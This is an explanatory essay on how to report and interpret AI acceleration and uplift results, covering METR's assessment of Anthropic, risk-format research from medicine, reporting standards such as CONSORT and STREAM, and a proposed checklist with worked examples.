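A speed-up compares two times for the same work, but the main result of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares two rates of progress. METR staff studied the company's internal data from August to October and interviewed about 15 people there. They tracked models' scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

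Since October 2025, the index had risen at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, explains this with an invented example in which an index that used to gain 15 points a year starts to gain 30. At the new rate, the index gains about as much in one year as it used to gain in two. This does not necessarily mean that the models are twice as capable, that staff finish their work in half the time, or that new models come out twice as often.

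METR's broader judgement was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the statistical interval, and METR was less certain still about loosely defined work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gives a reason for caution about such work, since none of the six models tested on real tasks from Epoch AI met the organisation's standard for an employee. The six included the two models that led Epoch AI's capabilities index.

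METR attributes most of the recent acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, so the 1.9 isn't the uplift from AI, either. If AI accounts for just over half of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the rate without AI would be about 1.45 times the old one, and AI would multiply that by about 1.3 (1.9 ÷ 1.45). AI's effect would be 1.9 only if AI accounted for the entire increase.

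Researchers' own productivity may have risen by more or less than this. METR had expected that any large acceleration would require a remarkable increase in other inputs, because research has diminishing returns and depends on computing power. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had earlier judged that AI made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to accelerate progress much. He also suggested that Claude Mythos Preview's high scores might come from an unusually large increase in training compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, which weakens that explanation.

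A ratio of trends depends on its baseline. METR warns that it may overestimate the acceleration if Anthropic's earlier growth was unusually slow. For example, if the index now gains 30 points a year, the ratio is 2 against an earlier rate of 15, but 1.5 against a more typical rate of 20. METR also lists reasons it might be underestimating the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates have recently risen further.

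The dividing date also affects the measured speedup, especially when one model stands out. Suppose an index gains 15 points a year and then jumps 8 points in two months. If the recent period starts just before the jump, the new rate is 48 points a year, or 3.2 times the old one. If it starts six months earlier, the new rate is about 23 points a year, or 1.6 times the old one.

Mythos Preview could have produced such a jump. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says the public models alone are consistent with a single step up at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. Including Anthropic's recent internal models makes that explanation harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But outsiders can't test those models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

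The ratio between two rates of progress also depends on the scale. For example, METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Suppose it rises from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 hours at six-month intervals. On a linear scale, the gains are 1, 2 and 4 hours, so progress seems to double in speed every six months. On a logarithmic scale, which Epoch AI uses to compare rates of progress, the three gains are equal, so progress has not accelerated. Progress twice as fast on that scale would mean that the time horizon doubles every three months.

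A time horizon is measured in hours, but it is not a speed-up. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. This doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 works twice as fast or saves its users 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the interval around the Opus 4.6 estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test.

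## Reporting conventions and the errors they prevent

Medical researchers have tested whether people judge a result differently when the same numbers appear in a different form. The Cochrane review *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (Akl, Oxman and colleagues, 2011) combines 35 of these studies, containing 83 comparisons. Its example is a drug that lowers the rate of hip fractures over three years from 10% to 5%, which can be reported as a relative reduction of 50%, an absolute reduction of 5 percentage points, or a number needed to treat of 20.

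The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, a unit that lets researchers combine studies with different rating scales. A positive number means the first format scored higher.

| Formats compared | Understanding | Perceived size of the effect | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative against absolute | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Relative against number needed to treat | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
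| Absolute against number needed to treat | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

People understood relative and absolute reductions about equally well, but they perceived the relative ones as larger and found them more persuasive. The gap in persuasiveness was 0.66 standard deviations, so if ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the relative figure was more persuaded than about 75% of those who saw the absolute one. The number needed to treat was the hardest to understand, which is a reason not to lead with its AI equivalent, the number of attempts per extra success.

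Whether a risk reduction was given in relative or absolute terms affected health professionals no less than patients and other consumers. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 94% of doctors called a drug effective when they saw its relative reduction in deaths, but only 68% did when they saw the same reduction expressed as 2 percentage points. The figures for patients were 90% and 67%.

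The Cochrane review has limits that matter for AI policy. None of the 35 studies involved policy makers, and none measured what people went on to do. The literature search ended in 2007, and Akl and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate quality.

Farmer and colleagues tested the formats on a real news story. In March 2019, the BBC published two versions of an article about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. One said that eating more mushrooms lowered the chance of impairment by 50%, and the other that impairment affected 9 in 100 people who ate the most mushrooms and 19 in 100 who ate the fewest. The analysis covered 1,093 readers who answered a survey afterwards.

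Readers who had seen only the 50% figure had to guess the two underlying rates. Their median guesses, 9 and 17 in 100, were close to the actual rates, but individual guesses were poor, with a median error of 11 points for the higher rate and 6 for the lower. Readers who had seen the actual rates recalled them with a median error of zero. They also found the story just as interesting and as easy to understand, which weakens the usual excuse for leaving the rates out.

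The readers were volunteers, and about 80% had a degree. Only people with suitable browser settings could receive the relative version, so the two groups may have differed slightly. The median guess may also be accurate only for health, where people have some idea of how common a condition is. For a new AI task, even specialists may lack that knowledge, as the virologists' forecasts for the Active Site trial showed.

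We found no comparable test of AI results in the machine-learning literature, though one may exist. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) is the closest we found. In it, people tried to detect deception with the help of a machine's predictions. Telling them that the machine was 50% accurate increased their trust in it. When the researchers also explained the 50% as a frequency, trust fell to about the level among people given no accuracy figure.

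Other experiments have varied the layout of AI documents instead of the form of the numbers. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a short card with a longer report, and *RiskRAG* (2025) compared a new kind of risk report with ordinary model cards. The medical findings probably apply to AI results because the arithmetic is the same, but nobody seems to have measured how strongly they apply.

### What the standards require

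*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current 30-item checklist for CONSORT, the main reporting standard for randomised trials in medicine. Item 26 requires trials to report each group's result and an effect size with a measure of precision, such as a 95% confidence interval. For yes-or-no outcomes, it requires both the absolute and the relative effect.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives two reasons for reporting both relative and absolute effects. Clinicians and lay people tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the relative figure, and the absolute difference carries over less well to populations with a different baseline. Its example table shows a complete result for death or continued dependence on oxygen among newborns.

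| Early treatment | Delayed selective treatment | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.9% (429 of 1,344) | 38.2% (514 of 1,346) | 0.84 (0.75 to 0.93) | −6.3 points (−9.9 to −2.7) |

Another of the document's model tables, on secondary outcomes in a trial of exercise after surgery, gives counts and odds ratios but no differences. After 12 months, 43 of 139 people with usual care had moderate to severe pain, compared with 22 of 135 in the exercise group. A reader could easily take the adjusted odds ratio of 2.41 to mean that pain was 2.4 times as common with usual care. Readers can calculate from the counts that it was 1.9 times as common, so even an incomplete table is fairly safe if it includes them.

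Publishing a rule does not ensure that researchers follow it. According to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, reviews have found that only 8% to 20% of published trials report both kinds of effect. Journals that endorse CONSORT publish more complete reports on most checklist items, though Hopewell and colleagues caution that the endorsement may not be the cause.

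*STREAM (ChemBio)* covers a different kind of evidence, the chemical and biological benchmark results that developers publish in model reports. It concerns the quality of the reporting and not of the tests themselves. Under its checklist, a developer should:

- state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out
- give representative statistics, such as the mean and maximum, with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs
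- describe who provided any human baseline and how their test differed from the model's
- if there is no human baseline, explain why and provide another comparison

The third of these requirements would expose a mismatch like the one in the study by Zhang and colleagues, where experts had far less time per question than the novices they were compared with. The checklist doesn't require developers to report absolute and relative changes together, so a developer can describe progress between two models using whichever sounds better. An appendix adds preliminary guidance on human uplift studies.

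For trials with people, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* requires an effect size in the original units, a standardised effect size, 95% intervals and exact P values. For success rates, the effect size in the original units should be the difference in percentage points. However, the guidelines list odds ratios among the standardised measures, so a paper could report the difference and an odds ratio, omit the ratio of success rates, and still leave readers with the "4.16 times" problem. Another guideline is to follow CONSORT, which partly addresses this, but CONSORT also accepts an odds ratio as the relative effect.

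| | CONSORT | STREAM | 2026 trial guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Randomised health trials | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Randomised trials of AI access |
| Effect size | Absolute and relative, for yes-or-no outcomes | Representative scores | Original units and a standardised measure |
| Baseline | What the comparison group actually received | Human baseline or an explained alternative | The counterfactual, named in the result |
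| Decisions made in advance | Primary and secondary outcomes | Whether the developer registered what would disprove its conclusions | Protocol and analysis plan |
| Floor and ceiling | No item | No item | One consideration in judging practical significance |

All three are weakest on the last row. The 2026 guidelines mention floor and ceiling effects in interpreting a result, but their rules on effect sizes and practical significance don't require researchers to state the lowest and highest scores obtainable. CONSORT's omission of these limits is understandable, because many medical outcomes, such as survival, don't have the guessing score and faulty answer key that AI benchmarks often have.

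### A checklist for uplift results

Combining the standards with the errors described in earlier sections gives eight items.

| What to report | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| Both success rates, with the counts behind them | Taking a large ratio for a high success rate, or a gap of one person for a pattern |
| The difference first and the ratio second | Treating a multiple of a tiny rate as a large gain |
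| An interval on the difference and on the ratio | Treating a lucky result as established, or an uncertain one as proof of no effect |
| The name of the measure | Reading an odds ratio as "times as likely", or percentage points as percent |
| What the comparison group had | Crediting AI with help that a search engine or an older model already gives |
| The lowest and highest scores obtainable in practice | Mistaking guesswork for skill, or a used-up test for a plateau in ability |
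| Every outcome the study measured | Taking the most striking result for a typical one |
| The primary outcome, fixed before anyone sees the results | Mistaking an outcome chosen afterwards for the one the study set out to test |

The first item is the most useful because readers can calculate every other measure from the counts. The baseline and the relative change are not an adequate substitute. Farmer and colleagues cite a study in which patients received those two numbers, and only 28% correctly identified the absolute benefit.

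The order in the second item is a judgement, because the medical studies compared formats shown separately and did not test the order of two formats shown together. Putting the difference first makes sense because people tend to overrate the ratio. For a rare catastrophe, it would be better to start with expected events per 10,000 attempts.

The reported confidence interval must be for the effect, such as the difference between groups. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* lists giving a separate interval for each group instead as a common error. Readers often conclude that there is no real difference if the two groups' intervals overlap, but overlap is not a reliable test.

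The practical ceiling is often unknown because finding it requires auditing the questions. When it is unknown, a report can state this and give the best human score for comparison. For a rubric score, the report also needs the number of people who completed the whole task.

After fixing the primary outcome in advance, researchers can still make changes under CONSORT if they report them and give a reason. The Active Site team did this when it had to switch significance tests because successes were rare. Listing every outcome also helps readers judge how much weight to give a later analysis. For example, the same trial's pooled estimate of 1.42 is useful when reported with the main result but misleading on its own.

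### Rewriting a headline

A newspaper headline such as "AI boosts success by 300%" literally means that success became four times as common. It could describe a rise from 0.1% to 0.4% or a rise from 25% to 100%.

Suppose the invented study behind it randomly assigned 200 novices to two groups of 100. A complete result sentence could read:

> Within eight hours, 12 of 100 novices with a chatbot and web search finished the whole task, compared with 3 of 100 with web search alone. The difference was 9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 17.1), or 4.0 times as many (95% interval 1.2 to 13.7).

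A second sentence would supply the rest: "The registered primary outcome was finishing the whole task, which nobody can do by guessing and trained staff do 95% of the time." If space is short, "AI helps 9 more novices in 100 finish task" is a fair headline and only a few words longer than the original.

The 2026 guidelines offer reviewers a similar fill-in sentence, with places for the population, the type of AI access, the effect and its interval, the outcome, the comparison and the study period, and a reminder that applying the result more widely needs more evidence. The sentence is a good test of whether a claim is specific enough, but it has only one place for an effect size and none for the two success rates, so "the odds of success were 4.4 times as high" would fit without either rate being reported.

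A results table should put every outcome in the same form. Here the invented study has one secondary outcome.

| Outcome | Web search only | With AI | Difference (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the task (primary) | 3 of 100 | 12 of 100 | +9 points (1.6 to 17.1) | 4.0 (1.2 to 13.7) |
| Reached the halfway point | 41 of 100 | 50 of 100 | +9 points (−4.7 to 22.3) | 1.2 (0.9 to 1.7) |

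Both gains are 9 points, but one ratio is more than three times the other. A reader who saw only the ratios might conclude that AI helps mainly with the second half of the task, which the table doesn't establish.

A chart of the primary outcome could follow this specification:

- **Left panel:** one dot per group on an axis from 0% to 100%, labelled "3 of 100" and "12 of 100".
- **Reference lines:** a dashed line at the practical ceiling of 95%, and another at the chance score if guessing can earn marks.
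- **Right panel:** the 9-point difference with its interval, on an axis that marks zero.
- **Caption:** the task, the time limit, what each group could use, and whether the outcome was the primary one.

On the full scale, both dots sit near the bottom, so readers can see that most people failed even with AI. On an axis that stopped at 15%, the AI group's dot would sit near the top. The full scale works badly for very rare outcomes, where 0.1% and 0.5% would look identical. A second panel that magnifies the bottom of the scale solves this if it is clearly labeled as magnified.

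The right panel is included because the separate intervals for two groups can overlap even when the interval for their difference excludes zero. That happens here, where the groups' 95% intervals overlap slightly, running from about 1.0% to 8.5% and from 7.0% to 19.8%.

### Description or hypothesis tests

Some researchers doubt that a single effect size should be the main result. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory argued this after running the pilot reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure, five with the internet and five with the internet and ChatGPT o1. Each person could make two attempts, and experts briefly helped anyone who got stuck.

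| Outcome | Internet only | With ChatGPT | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 40 points | 3.0 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 20 points | 1.3 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20 points | 1.5 |

A headline writer could use results from the same ten people to claim either "AI triples success" or "AI raises success by a third". Neither headline would be justified, because the interval for the 40-point difference runs from about −16 to +73 points. The team says only that the results are consistent with uplift.

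The Los Alamos team argues that formal hypothesis testing doesn't suit uplift studies, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcomes are too hard to measure. It recommends recording the number and type of mistakes at each stage, and giving observations of how people use the AI as much weight as the numbers. It also recommends letting people who fail one stage go on to the next, so that everyone attempts every stage.

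In the pilot, some volunteers said that the model's long answers slowed them down. The team's full table of individual results lets readers check its account. According to the text, one more person in the control group succeeded on the second attempt, but the table shows two.

The team also recommends tasks that hardly anyone can finish without AI. This helps detect a difference in success rates but makes their ratio unstable. For easy tasks, the team suggests adding obstacles such as a time limit. The baseline then describes people working under that limit, and the report must state this. Otherwise, a faster way to a result people could reach without AI could look like a new capability.

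Even a descriptive study needs enough participants. As a rule of thumb, the team suggests a group of at least 100 if a determined attacker has only a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, so that the study can detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. With 100 people, the chance of seeing a 1-in-100 event at least once is only 63%, and raising it to 95% takes about 300 people.

The 2026 guidelines take the opposite view on statistical tests. For new claims about what AI causes, they set the threshold at P < 0.005, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05, because early studies set precedents and false positives could mislead the field. They cite evidence from the social and behavioural sciences, where effects in repeat studies are typically less than half the original estimates.

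The stricter threshold makes real effects harder to detect. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 0.05 level has only about a 50% chance at the 0.005 level, and needs about 70% more participants to get back to 80%. The invented trial above has a P value of about 0.03, so it would not meet the 0.005 threshold despite its fourfold ratio. Marcus's objection to OpenAI's strict statistical correction would apply here too. The guidelines reduce this problem by recommending that researchers treat P values as degrees of evidence instead of a pass or fail.

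The two positions are closer than they sound, because the guidelines also require chat logs, interviews or other qualitative data. They disagree mainly about what to do when a study is small. With only a description, readers can't tell an effect from chance, and writers can choose from many memorable anecdotes. A strict trial gives a more trustworthy number, but it may take months, and by then people may no longer use the model. A small study can reasonably be published as a description, with its counts and intervals, as long as nobody presents its ratio as a measurement of uplift.

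### Withholding details for security

Some details of dangerous-capability tests could help an attacker. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers leave these details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as an AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. Readers then have to trust that body, because they can't check the withheld details for errors it missed.

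This arrangement fits awkwardly with the 2026 guidelines, which say that the strength of a claim should depend on how far others can verify it. Their first three levels, each building on the one before, are disclosing what the researchers did, sharing the materials, and having an independent party confirm them. On a strict reading, a study with secret data can't get past the first level, even if a government institute has checked everything. A separate category for confidential but independently checked studies would be fairer.

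Secrecy rarely justifies omitting the numbers on the checklist, such as the score range missing from Anthropic's 2025 trial. Developers who withhold a laboratory protocol or grading rubric can still publish the counts, intervals and maximum score, which the independent reviewer can verify.
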